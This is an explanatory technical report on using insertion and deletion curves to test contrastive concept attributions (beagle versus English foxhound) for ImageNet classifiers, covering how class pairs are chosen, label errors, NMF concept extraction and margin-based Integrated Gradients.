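# Insertion and deletion curves as tests of concept attributions on ImageNet class pairs

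## What insertion and deletion curves test

Image classifiers confuse beagles with English foxhounds, which look alike. To explain why a classifier labeled a photograph "beagle" rather than "English foxhound", an explanation method lists visual features and gives each one a score. Insertion and deletion curves test these scores. A researcher removes the features from the model's computation one at a time, in the order the scores give, or adds them in that order to an empty starting point, and plots the model's output at each step. If the scores are right, the features at the top of the list should change the output more than other features would.

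Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, use the two breeds as their running example. They ask "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact to explain and Q is the alternative, or foil. This form of question comes from philosophy and the social sciences, where researchers have found that people usually want to know only the causes that explain why one event happened instead of another.

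### Classes, logits and concepts

ImageNet-1k is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and much of the research on explaining image classifiers uses models trained on it. The classes come from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges word meanings in a tree. The classes are the leaves, and broader groups such as dogs, mammals and vehicles are above them. Beagle and English foxhound are both in the dog branch, while beagle and fire engine share only the broadest groups, near the root. So distance in the tree roughly measures how close two classes are in meaning, though a classifier may well confuse classes that are far apart.

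A neural network classifier turns an image into numbers, layer by layer. The list of numbers at a given layer is the image's activation there. The last stage converts the activation into one raw score per class, the logit, and a standard formula then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities: each class gets exp(z), where z is its logit, divided by the sum of that quantity over all classes. For a target class a (beagle) and a foil class b (English foxhound), the logit margin is

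M = z_a − z_b.

Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels in their ratio, so the logarithm of the ratio is exactly M. With logits of 12 for beagle and 10.5 for foxhound, the margin is 1.5 and beagle is about 4.5 times as probable as foxhound, whatever the other 998 logits are. The margin is therefore a natural quantity to explain when comparing two classes.

A concept, in this literature, is a direction in activation space that tends to respond to one recognisable visual feature, such as stripes or grass. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector, or CAV, to represent such a direction. To find the CAV for stripes, a user collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, fits a linear classifier that separates their activations, and takes the vector perpendicular to the boundary. Later methods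 find the vectors without hand-picked pictures, by looking for a small set of vectors, the concept basis, such that a weighted sum of them approximates each activation. The weight on concept i is its concept coefficient, u_i, which measures how much of that concept the image's activation contains.

An activation can contain a concept that doesn't affect the network's decision. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn, where the activation may well register grass that the network may not need to recognise the dog. A concept attribution scores how much each concept contributed to a chosen output. Visser and colleagues use the logit margin as that output and call their signed score contrastive concept importance (CCI), which is positive when a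 concept favours beagle over foxhound and negative when it favours foxhound.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. They explain that asking people whether an attribution makes sense is the wrong test because it measures only plausibility. A person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

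In image classification, an explanation can easily look right to people but describe the model inaccurately, because a classifier can rely on cues that a person would ignore. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, mention a model that detects cows by the grass around them. They also point out that if a model recognises a car partly by the road, a scoring scheme that rewards explanations for staying inside a human-drawn box around the car will penalise the correct explanation. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, found a real case. For the ImageNet class "basketball", their method ranked the players' jerseys as more important than the ball. They then checked 50 training images of the class, and 48 contained a jersey. If that ranking is right, more people would accept an explanation that named the ball, even though it would describe the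 model less accurately.

An explanation's usefulness to people doesn't show that it is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, so their performance would improve, even though none of the highlights would accurately describe what the model did.

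Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers rely on proxies such as removal tests. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, these tests assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. They also expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, since an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because different proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. I see no reason why images would be different.

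### From ranked pixels to ranked concepts

The curves began as a test for heatmaps, which colour each pixel of an image by its importance to the classification. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) set out to measure heatmap quality without relying on human judgement. They ordered the regions of an image from most to least relevant according to the heatmap, replaced them one by one with random pixel values, and recorded the class score after each replacement. A good ordering makes the score fall steeply, which leaves a large area over the curve. They replaced 100 patches of 9 by 9 pixels, about 16% of each image, in 5,040 images from each of three datasets, one of them ImageNet, and compared three kinds of heatmap with a random ordering. On one dataset, heatmaps built from the gradient of the class score did worse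 than the random ordering.

Petsiuk and colleagues gave the deletion test its current name and added the reverse test, insertion. Deletion measures the probability of the predicted class as the most important pixels are removed, and a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion measures the same probability as pixels are restored to a blurred image, most important first, and a larger area is better.

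Insertion and deletion curves can rank the same methods differently. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) found in *Making Sense of Dependence* that spread-out heatmaps tend to do better on insertion and sharp ones on deletion. They favour deletion because it starts from the real image and at first stays close to it, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary baseline far from any real image.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied the idea to concepts instead of pixels. They divided 1,000 ImageNet validation images from 100 classes into segments, assigned each segment to a concept, and then edited the images by adding or removing concepts in order of importance. Removing the top five concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. Adding only the top five brought accuracy "within 80%" of its original level, which presumably means four fifths of it. They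 also plotted random and reversed orderings for comparison.

In *CRAFT* (2023), Fel, Picard and colleagues moved the edit inside the network. They wrote each activation as a weighted sum of concepts, rebuilt it with only the most important concepts or without them, and passed the result through the remaining layers to see how the logit changed. The paper with the St Bernard example then named the two procedures C-Deletion and C-Insertion. C-Deletion sets concept coefficients to zero in decreasing order of importance, while C-Insertion starts with all coefficients at zero and restores them. Fel and colleagues write that the concepts return in "increasing order of importance". This looks like a slip, because they also treat a higher insertion score as better, which makes sense only if the important concepts return first.

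All of these curves track the score of a single class or the accuracy of its prediction. Visser and colleagues instead track the logit margin between two classes, across 202 class pairs. They report only deletion curves, so the case for using insertion curves on class pairs depends on the older single-class work.

### Why a test on one class does not settle a claim about two

In a signed attribution of the margin, the size of a concept's score predicts how far the margin will move when that concept is deleted, and the sign predicts the direction. Deleting a concept that favours beagle should shrink the beagle-over-foxhound margin, and deleting one that favours foxhound should widen it. We expect some movement whichever concept is deleted, so the ranking has to do better than other rankings, such as a random order or the order of importance for beagle alone.

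An example with invented numbers shows how the one-class and two-class tests can disagree. Suppose an image's activation contains three concepts whose effects are additive.

| Concept | Adds to beagle logit | Adds to foxhound logit | Adds to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drooping ears | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Coat pattern | +2 | +4 | −2 |
| Muzzle shape | +1 | −2 | +3 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The concepts, ranked by importance for beagle, are ears, coat and muzzle. Deleting them in that order lowers the beagle logit from 8 to 3, then 1, then 0. No other order lowers it faster, so the ranking passes the one-class test perfectly. But the same deletions leave beagle's margin over foxhound at 1, then raise it to 3, then lower it to 0. The ears therefore have no effect on the choice between the breeds, and the coat is evidence for foxhound. Deleting the muzzle first lowers the margin from 1 to −2, which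 puts foxhound ahead. Insertion also shows that the muzzle favors beagle, since adding it alone to an empty baseline raises the margin from 0 to 3.

Real networks show something like this. In the beagle basis of Visser and colleagues, one concept that ranks high for beagle matters much less for the choice between beagle and foxhound, and another counts strongly towards foxhound. Unlike in the example, though, effects in a real network need not add up. If two concepts can substitute for each other, deleting either one alone may barely change the margin even though the decision depends on having at least one of them.

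Single-class outputs can also mislead in other ways. Adding the same number to all 1,000 logits leaves every probability unchanged, so a concept that does only this will look important on a curve of the beagle logit even though it changes no prediction. A curve of the beagle probability avoids this problem, but the probability can drop because the basset logit rose, a change unrelated to foxhounds.

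Samek and colleagues had already encountered the contrastive question, why an image belongs to one class rather than another, with handwritten digits. A heatmap that highlights the whole of a "3" does not help explain why the digit is not an "8" or a "9", because a "3" differs from those digits partly in the strokes missing on its left side. Their curves still measured one class score at a time.

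### Two meanings of "pair"

In published ImageNet tests, "pair" can mean two things. A class pair is a target and a foil, in that order, and swapping them reverses the sign of the margin. A concept-class pair is one concept tested on one class, such as "blue eyes" and "Siberian husky", with no foil.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan et al., 2026) uses the second sense. One of its metrics averages, over a set of concept-class pairs, how closely each concept's vector lines up with the direction that raises the logit of the class it is paired with. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi et al., 2024) likewise scores a concept such as "striped" against a single class such as "zebra". It can score the same concept for several classes, but subtracting one class's score from another's would not recover the effect on the margin, because the method keeps only positive contributions and rescales them for each class.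 A test on many concept-class pairs may therefore involve no comparison between classes.

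## Choosing the class pairs, the classifier and the images

ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes, which make 999,000 ordered pairs of a target and a foil. Visser and colleagues tested 202 of these pairs, about one in 5,000, on a single classifier. Anyone running such a test must choose the classifier, pairs and photographs before extracting any concepts, and these choices can change the result even if the attribution method stays the same.

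Their classifier is nf_resnet50.ra2_in1k, from an open collection of image models called TIMM. According to Hugging Face's *Model card for nf_resnet50.ra2_in1k*, it is a ResNet, a common type of image network, without the usual normalisation layers, and has 25.6 million parameters. It reduces an image to 2,048 numbers, which a single linear layer turns into logits. Visser and colleagues chose it because it performs well overall but still confuses difficult or similar classes. This is sensible, because a classifier that almost never mistook a beagle for a foxhound would leave few doubtful decisions to explain. But the results are specific to this network, because another one would confuse different pairs.

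The paper describes "a range of ImageNet class pairs" but does not say whether the 202 pairs were drawn by confusion, by WordNet distance or at random, or how many share a target. From the paper alone, a reader can't tell what population the average over these pairs describes, though the selection rule may be recoverable from the published code.

### Confused, distant and random pairs

A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier gives each label to the images of each class. Choosing the pairs the classifier confuses most often gives the comparisons people are most likely to ask about. But both logits in these pairs tend to respond to the same concepts, so a contrastive ranking probably differs most from a ranking for the target alone. A sample of only confusable pairs would therefore exaggerate how much contrastive scores add in general.

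Distant pairs have the opposite problem. Suppose the foil in the invented example above were fire engine, and none of the three concepts changed the fire engine logit. The ears would then add 5 to the margin, the coat 2 and the muzzle 1, the same amounts they add to the beagle logit. The ranking for beagle alone would also be the correct contrastive ranking, so a good curve would show only that the method can explain the beagle logit.

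Random pairs give a fair estimate of the average over all pairs, but most random pairs are distant. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) note in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that dog breeds make up more than 10% of ImageNet-1k. Even so, only two or three of 202 random pairs would consist of two dog breeds.

Confusion counts are also noisy. The validation set, which researchers use for evaluation because the test labels are not public, has 50 images per class. If a classifier mistakes 10% of beagles for foxhounds in the long run, the count in a sample of 50 could easily be anywhere from one to nine. Pairs reach the top of the list partly by luck, so their confusion rates will tend to be lower on new images. The training set has roughly 1,300 images per class, but the network was fitted to those images and probably makes fewer mistakes on them.

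Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, grouped classes that often appeared together among a ResNet50's top few predictions for the training images. They used a topic model, treating each image's list of top classes as a short document. Screwdriver and syringe ended up close to each other, although they are far apart in WordNet. For one photograph of a screwdriver, another network gave screwdriver a probability of 0.49 and syringe 0.38, a difference of only about 0.25 in logits. A confusion matrix would count that image as correct without showing how close the decision was.

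Xie and colleagues also list how earlier researchers chose a foil. Some took the class with the second-highest probability, some let the user choose, and others contrasted the target with all other classes together. The second-ranked class is a natural foil for explaining one image, but it changes from image to image, so it doesn't give a fixed pair of classes to average over.

WordNet distance is easy to compute and does not depend on the classifier, but the same number of steps can mean different degrees of similarity in different branches of the tree. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and called the result ReImageNet. They first grouped the classes by shared WordNet parents, but many of the groups made little sense and they had to revise them by hand. Dogs divided neatly into terriers, hounds and other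 groups, but the researchers kept all 59 bird classes in one group because they found no clean way to split them.

Since confusion and WordNet distance measure different things, it seems best to sample pairs from all four combinations and report each separately.

| | Often confused | Rarely confused |
|---|---|---|
| Close in WordNet | beagle, English foxhound | beagle, Rhodesian ridgeback |
| Far apart in WordNet | screwdriver, syringe | beagle, fire engine |

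### Reversed pairs and shared classes

Each class pair is worth testing in both directions. Visser and colleagues use ten concepts specific to the target class, so swapping target and foil also replaces the concepts. If the concepts and images stayed the same, the swap would only flip the sign of every result. With a basis built for beagles, a feature that only foxhounds have may have no vector. The test can then measure evidence for foxhound only through features that beagles share, like the coat pattern in the invented example. A foxhound basis can include the missing features but may leave out those that only beagles have. A method could therefore pass in one direction and fail in the other.

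Pairs that share a target are not independent observations. Twenty pairs that compare beagle with different foils all use the same beagle concepts and logit, and usually the same photographs. If the beagle concepts are poor, all twenty curves will be worse.

The effect on the error bars can be large. Suppose a study pairs each of 20 targets with ten foils, giving 200 pairs, and the results for any two pairs with the same target have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5 times what it would be for independent pairs. The 200 pairs give about as precise an average as 36 independent ones, and a confidence interval that ignores this is less than half as wide as it should be. One remedy is to resample whole target classes, each with all its foils, when computing the interval, though some dependence remains if the same foils recur across targets.

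In Visser and colleagues' WordNet experiment, pairs share classes by design. For each of 12 target classes, they moved the foil progressively farther away in the tree. This is a good way to measure how distance affects a given target, but for generalising to other targets the sample size is closer to 12 than to the number of pairs. Their main sample did not need any overlap, since 202 pairs with no class in common would use only 404 of the 1,000 classes.

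### Which images to average over

The set of images labelled "beagle" does not depend on the classifier's predictions. It includes beagles that the classifier predicts to be foxhounds, for which the margin starts below zero. This set suits questions about how the classifier treats beagles in general.

For their beagle example, Visser and colleagues instead averaged the concept scores over images that the classifier predicted to be beagles. This set is suited to explaining why the classifier predicts "beagle", and it rightly includes any foxhounds misclassified as beagles. Beagle has the highest logit on all these images, so the margin over any foil starts positive. Removing concepts in a random order therefore also tends to lower the margin, so a falling curve alone is weak evidence.

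Visser and colleagues also suggest averaging over confused images. If foxhound is the foil, a beagle that the classifier calls a foxhound has a negative margin, and a foxhound that it calls a beagle has a positive one. An average over both may start near zero and describe neither group, so each direction of confusion needs its own curve. There may also be very few images, since at a confusion rate of 10% the validation set would supply about five in each direction.

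Some apparent confusions are labelling mistakes. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that classifiers tend to get wrong, and half of its 10,980 images come from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compares those images with ReImageNet and finds that 32% of the 5,464 with a settled annotation have no correct label. Volkov and colleagues estimate that about 12% of labels in the whole validation set are wrong. The evidence on ImageNet-A, another benchmark of difficult images, is mixed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports no measurable excess of label errors there, while Volkov and colleagues, who looked only at images on which two strong models agreed, estimated an error rate of 14.8%, compared with 2.6% for the same classes in ImageNet. With only a handful of confused images per pair, someone can look at them all. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes a manual review of every remaining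 mistake made by a few top models.

Whichever set a researcher uses, it is better to rank the concepts on one part of it and draw the curves on another. An average score over 25 photographs depends partly on which 25 they are. A concept may come first because those photographs happen to contain a lot of it, and the same photographs will then make the ranking look better than it is. When the last layer is linear, the ranking can even determine part of the result in advance, as a later section explains. Visser and colleagues do not mention using separate images for ranking and testing. With 50 images per class, a researcher can rank on one half, test on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. When the explanation is of a single image, its ranking has to be tested on that image, but the image can still be left out of the set used to extract the concepts.

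The two sides of a split also have to contain different images. Kisel and colleagues report that 797 validation images have exact copies in the training set, always under a different class label. They also found near-duplicates. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, so almost any random split puts that building on both sides.

Using training images to extract and rank concepts, and validation images to draw the curves, would leave more data for each step, but the two sets can differ in content. For the class "canoe", the training images mainly show canoes, with some kayaks and other boats, while the validation images all show kayaks. A poor curve for this class might then reflect that difference instead of a bad ranking.

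### Overlapping classes and wrong labels

Once the class pair and the images are fixed, a deletion curve uses only the classifier's logits, so a wrong label can't make an accurate ranking fail. Faulty labels affect earlier steps: what the classifier learns, which pairs it appears to confuse, and which images enter the test.

Estimates of these faults have risen. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) put label errors at 6% or more of the validation set. Volkov and colleagues more recently estimated about 12%, including 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Their estimate will probably be revised, because the annotators were not experts on wildlife and saw model predictions while they worked.

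Many images also show more than one object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports objects from at least two classes in more than a fifth of images. Volkov and colleagues gave several labels to 33.3%, and *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports roughly 40% for a selection of 625 classes. The count depends on how thoroughly annotators look, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their high rate to initially labelling every object they could find. In their data, 28,685 images, or 57%, have a single label that agrees with the original one. Keeping only those would leave an average of about 29 images per class.

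The margin between two classes means something different when an image contains both as separate objects. Xie and colleagues show a photograph for which a ResNet50 gives cello a probability of 0.839, acoustic guitar 0.081 and violin 0.021. Cello and violin are competing labels for one instrument, while the guitar label refers to another instrument in the picture. Removing a concept that responds to the cello would probably lower the margin of cello over guitar, even if the classifier can easily tell the two apart. It therefore makes sense to leave out images that contain both classes as separate objects when testing how the classifier distinguishes them. The boxes that Volkov and colleagues drew around objects make this possible for the validation set.

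Sometimes the classes themselves are the problem. Kisel and colleagues found 151 classes that overlap with others or usually appear alongside them, and sorted these into 48 groups. The table gives an example of each relationship and its likely effect on the margin.

| Relationship | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two names for the same thing | sunglasses, sunglass | Both logits move together and the margin stays near zero |
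| One class includes the other | tusker, African elephant | Evidence for the elephant often supports both classes |
| One is part of the other | computer keyboard, space bar | The margin may depend on how closely the photograph is framed |
| The two usually occur together | anemone fish, sea anemone | The margin compares two objects in one picture |

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had already listed laptop and notebook, and missile and projectile, as essentially duplicate pairs. If two classes contain indistinguishable images in equal numbers, the training loss is lowest when the classifier gives both the same probability, which makes the margin zero. Any remaining margin comes from noise or from accidental differences between the two sets of photographs. Dividing a curve by its starting value then exaggerates small changes. If the margin starts at 0.05, a change of 0.1 counts as 200%.

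Choosing pairs that a classifier often confuses makes this problem worse. Kisel and colleagues found their problem classes by clustering those on which a strong classifier had high error rates and checking the clusters by hand. A search for confused pairs will therefore pick up many of the same classes. Researchers can check their pairs against the published list and either drop the overlapping ones or report them separately.

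Two classes with distinct names can also contain many images of the same thing. Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel the validation images of four animals in the weasel family. Only one of the 50 images labelled "black-footed ferret" showed that species, while 80% showed domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. Domestic ferrets also made up 40% of the "polecat" images. A curve for polecat over black-footed ferret would mostly test how the classifier separates two collections of ferret photographs. The attribution might describe that separation accurately, but a reader who trusted the class names would draw the wrong conclusion about what distinguishes the species.

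Concepts extracted from training images can have the same faults. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, on the training images labelled "tiger cat", and it classified 23.8% of them as tigers. They take this as an estimate of how many are tigers, so a stripe concept extracted from that class may come partly from tigers. ReImageNet cannot filter these images out because it covers only the validation set.

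## Extracting the concepts and scoring them for a pair

The next task is to turn the classifier's activations into a short list of concepts, each with a signed score for beagle over foxhound. The first step is to split the network into an encoder, g, which turns an image x into an activation g(x), and a head, h, which turns the activation into logits. Visser and colleagues split it just before the last layer, so the encoder outputs 2,048 numbers and the head is a single linear layer.

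This is the usual place to cut the network. When Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from successive blocks of a ResNet50, the last one did best on their measures. However, features tend to merge near the output, because training pulls together the activations of all images in a class. *CRAFT* partly remedies this by taking the 10% of image crops where a hard-to-read concept is strongest and extracting sub-concepts from them at an earlier layer. The network is no longer linear from that layer to the logits, which makes the scoring harder.

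### From photographs to coefficients

Visser and colleagues largely follow the CRAFT procedure, which begins with all the images that the classifier assigns to one class. Fel and colleagues include the misclassified images because a basis built only from correct predictions could miss the features that lead to mistakes. CRAFT then takes crops of these images and enlarges them, so one crop may show an ear and another a patch of grass. Ghorbani and colleagues had instead cut out segments and filled the space around them with a constant value, which can create artefacts. Crops are less likely to do so because many networks are trained on cropped images.

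The activations of n crops form a matrix A with n rows and 2,048 columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product is close to A:

A ≈ U W^T.

Each of the r columns of W is a concept activation vector with 2,048 entries. Each row of U holds the r concept coefficients of one crop. The algorithm minimises ½‖A − U W^T‖², half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and U W^T. With 1,000 crops and ten concepts, A has about two million entries, while U and W together have about 30,000, so the factorisation has to discard much of the information in A.

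NMF needs activations without negative entries. Encoders that end with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meet this condition. Because a concept can only add to an activation, the vectors tend to represent separate parts of the image.

Finding the best U and W together is computationally hard, but finding one while holding the other fixed is easy. Algorithms therefore alternate between the two until the error stops falling. The result is only a local minimum, and another starting point may lead to different concepts. Repeating the extraction from several starting points is worthwhile because a ranking that holds for only one of them reflects that run of the algorithm as much as the classifier. Doubling a concept's vector and halving its coefficients also leaves the product unchanged, but this ambiguity is harmless.

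Once W is fixed, the researcher can find the coefficients u of any new image x, including a whole photograph, by using non-negative least squares to minimise ½‖g(x) − u W^T‖² subject to u ≥ 0. To compute a deletion curve, the researcher later sets these coefficients to zero.

### What each method allows a concept to be

NMF is one of several ways to find a concept basis. Fel and colleagues showed that k-means clustering, principal component analysis (PCA) and NMF all solve the same problem, approximating A by U W^T, under different constraints. They compared the three methods on ten ImageNet classes. The table gives their ResNet50 figures for relative reconstruction error and instability. Instability measures how much the concepts change when the method runs on different subsets of the images. Lower values are better for both.

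| Method | What a concept is | What its coefficient can be | Error | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | The centre of a cluster of activations | 1 for a single concept, 0 for all others | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| PCA | A direction of high variance, at right angles to the others | Any number, including negative ones | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| NMF | A vector with no negative entries | Zero or any positive number | 0.57 | 0.14 |

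Ghorbani and colleagues used k-means in their method, ACE. K-means assigns each activation to exactly one cluster, so it cannot describe an activation as a mix of an ear and a patch of grass. The activation's deletion curve would have only one step, because removing its single concept leaves nothing.

PCA rebuilds activations more accurately than any other method with the same number of vectors, but its concepts are hard to interpret because their coefficients can be negative, and a photograph can't contain a negative amount of grass. PCA can also miss a feature that every image shares, such as the head in a set of dog photographs, because a constant feature adds no variance. Its concepts also change a lot from one subset of images to another, which is a problem because they are supposed to describe the classifier.

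*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which replaces the clustering in ACE with matrix factorisation. The paper compared several factorisations, and NMF did best both in computational tests and with human subjects. NMF allows an image to contain several concepts in different amounts, though it is slightly less accurate than PCA. Its concept vectors need not be at right angles, so two concepts can overlap, which makes it harder to remove one without disturbing the other.

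A newer option is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of concepts while using only a few for any one image. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, describe sparse autoencoders as a promising approach from language model research that some researchers have recently applied to vision models. An autoencoder can learn from all 1,000 classes at once and give every class the same list of concepts. Visser and colleagues name this as a next step for their own method.

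### How many concepts, and from which class

Visser and colleagues extract ten concepts per class, which they consider compact but sufficient to describe the model's predictions. Kumar and Ahuja criticize earlier researchers for setting this number arbitrarily. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) varied it from 5 to 50 on a ResNet-34, using a modified form of NMF, and found that insertion and deletion scores improved sharply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off. Ten is in the range where more concepts still helped, but those scores measure accuracy on single classes, so the best number for a class pair could be different.

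The number of concepts also affects how to read a curve. Two deleted concepts make up 20% of a basis of 10 but only 8% of a basis of 25. A small basis may combine ears and muzzle in one vector, even though they affect the margin differently. A large basis may split the ears across two vectors, so deleting either one shows only part of the effect. Running the same test with 10 and 25 concepts would show whether a result depends on this choice.

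The basis also has to come from some set of images. Visser and colleagues fit theirs to the target class, though their formula accepts any basis. The advantage of fitting to the target is that the same ten beagle concepts serve for every foil, so a reader can see how a concept's score changes when the foil changes from foxhound to Rhodesian ridgeback. The disadvantage is that features found only in foxhounds may have no vector, as noted in the discussion of reversed pairs.

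A joint basis, fitted to equal numbers of beagle and foxhound crops, could represent those features. If the total stays at ten concepts, however, each breed gets fewer of its own. Combining ten beagle vectors with ten foxhound vectors avoids that, but both sets will probably include a nearly identical vector for a hound's ear. Least squares can then divide the coefficient between the two almost arbitrarily, and deleting one leaves the other in place.

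### Comparing the rebuilt margin with the true one

The concept scores explain the logits that the head computes from the rebuilt activation u W^T, but the classifier's decision depends on the original activation g(x). If the two activations give different margins, even a perfect explanation of the rebuilt margin may explain the decision poorly.

A basis fitted to the target makes this more likely for the foil's logit. Suppose an activation has only three entries, (3, 1, 2), and the beagle basis has two concepts, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The third entry responds to a foxhound feature that the basis lacks. The coefficients are 3 and 1, and the rebuilt activation is (3, 1, 0). Let the head compute the two logits as follows:

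- beagle = 2 × first entry + second entry
- foxhound = first entry + second entry + 2 × third entry

Rebuilding the activation leaves the beagle logit at 7 but lowers the foxhound logit from 8 to 4, so the margin goes from −1 to 3. The classifier originally gives foxhound the higher logit, but the concept scores would explain a higher logit for beagle. The numbers are invented, but the reconstruction error is realistic. The rebuilt activation differs from the original by 53% of its length, slightly less than the 57% that Fel and colleagues measured for NMF on a ResNet50.

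For a linear head, the error in the margin is (θ_a − θ_b) · δ, where δ is the rebuilt activation minus the original and θ_a and θ_b are the head's weights for the two classes. NMF keeps δ small on average but does not use the direction θ_a − θ_b. A small error along that direction can therefore reverse the sign of a narrow margin, even though a large error at right angles to it would leave the margin unchanged.

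Bhusal and colleagues measured how much this matters for predictions. They rebuilt the activations of images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and passed them through its head. With CRAFT's concepts, only 40% of the predictions for the class "train" stayed the same. For English springers, a dog breed, all the predictions stayed the same but the probabilities shifted considerably. Across their ImageNet classes, ICE had a lower squared reconstruction error than CRAFT, 0.296 compared with 0.451. Yet ICE changed the probabilities more, with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, of 0.359 compared with 0.240. So the basis with the lowest reconstruction error doesn't necessarily preserve the logits best.

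Their own method, FACE, adds the KL divergence between the original and rebuilt predictions to the quantity that NMF minimises. This reduced the divergence to 0.220 on the ResNet-34, and from CRAFT's 0.400 to 0.221 on MobileNetV2, a smaller network. The correction is sensible for a single class but doesn't preserve the margin for every foil, because KL divergence weights each class by its original probability. Suppose the probability of "fire engine" for a photograph of a beagle fell from one in a million to one in a hundred million. The divergence would be less than 0.00001, but the margin of beagle over fire engine would rise by 4.6. For a class pair, penalising the error in the margin itself would be more direct.

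Zhang and colleagues had earlier checked their reconstructions by measuring the error in the target's logit as a fraction of that logit. Kumar and Ahuja object that this ignores errors in all the other classes. Also measuring the error in the foil's logit would not be enough, because the two errors can cancel or add up in the margin. For example, the margin is unchanged if rebuilding lowers both logits by 2, but it is wrong by 2 if rebuilding raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1. A study of class pairs should therefore report the difference between the true and rebuilt margins for each pair, and the share of images on which the two margins have the same sign.

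Visser and colleagues describe NMF as lossy and advise caution about the absolute size of their scores, but they do not quantify the difference between the two margins. As a partial safeguard, they test the ranking on both the original and the rebuilt activations.

### Scoring concepts for one class

Three kinds of score are common for a single class, and they measure slightly different things. Kim and colleagues introduced the first, TCAV, together with concept activation vectors. It uses the derivative of the class's logit in the direction of a concept. In terms of coefficients, this is ∂z/∂u_i, the rate at which the logit changes as the amount of concept i in the image increases. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this derivative is positive.

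A derivative describes only small changes, so it can miss the effect of deleting a whole concept. Suppose the beagle logit rises by 4 as the ear coefficient goes from 0 to 1, and further increases have no effect. For an image with an ear coefficient of 2, the derivative is zero, although deleting the ears would lower the logit by 4. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues also object that the gradients of neural networks are noisy, and that they get noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output.

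The method scores each concept by its total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, passes it through the head, and repeats this many times. The total Sobol index of concept i is the average variance in the output that remains when the random numbers for all other concepts are held fixed, divided by the total variance. The index includes the concept's interactions with other concepts, so it can detect a concept that matters only in combination with another.

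A variance can't be negative, so a Sobol index has no sign and can't show which class in a pair a concept supports. In the invented example from the start of the report, the ears add 0 to the margin of beagle over foxhound, the coat −2 and the muzzle +3. When effects are additive, each index is the squared effect divided by the sum of the squares. The ears get 0, the coat 4/13 or 0.31, and the muzzle 9/13 or 0.69. These indices correctly order the concepts by the size of their effect, but they don't show that the coat counts towards foxhound. Deleting concepts in this order would remove evidence for both breeds, with no prediction of which way the margin should move at each step.

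Integrated Gradients keeps the sign. It moves the coefficients in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values, averages the derivative for each concept along that path, and multiplies the average by the total change in the concept's coefficient. In the example of the ears whose effect levels off, the derivative is 4 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 2. Multiplying by the coefficient, also 2, gives 4, which is how much deleting the concept would lower the logit. Fel and colleagues approximated the average with 30 points along the path.

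### Contrastive concept importance

Visser and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to the margin. They first write the rebuilt margin as a function of the coefficients:

M̂(u) = z_a(u W^T) − z_b(u W^T).

The contrastive concept importance of concept i for an image is then

CCI_i = (u_i − u′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂M̂/∂u_i dα,

where u′ is the baseline and the derivative is taken at u′ + α(u − u′), the point a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the image's coefficients. They set every baseline coefficient to zero, which represents an image with none of the concepts.

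As before, a positive score favours beagle and a negative one favours foxhound. Because the scores come from Integrated Gradients, they add up to M̂(u) − M̂(0), the difference between the rebuilt margin and the margin at the baseline. They therefore leave out any part of the true margin lost in rebuilding the activation. When the head is linear, the integral reduces to a product, and a later section explains what that means for the deletion test.

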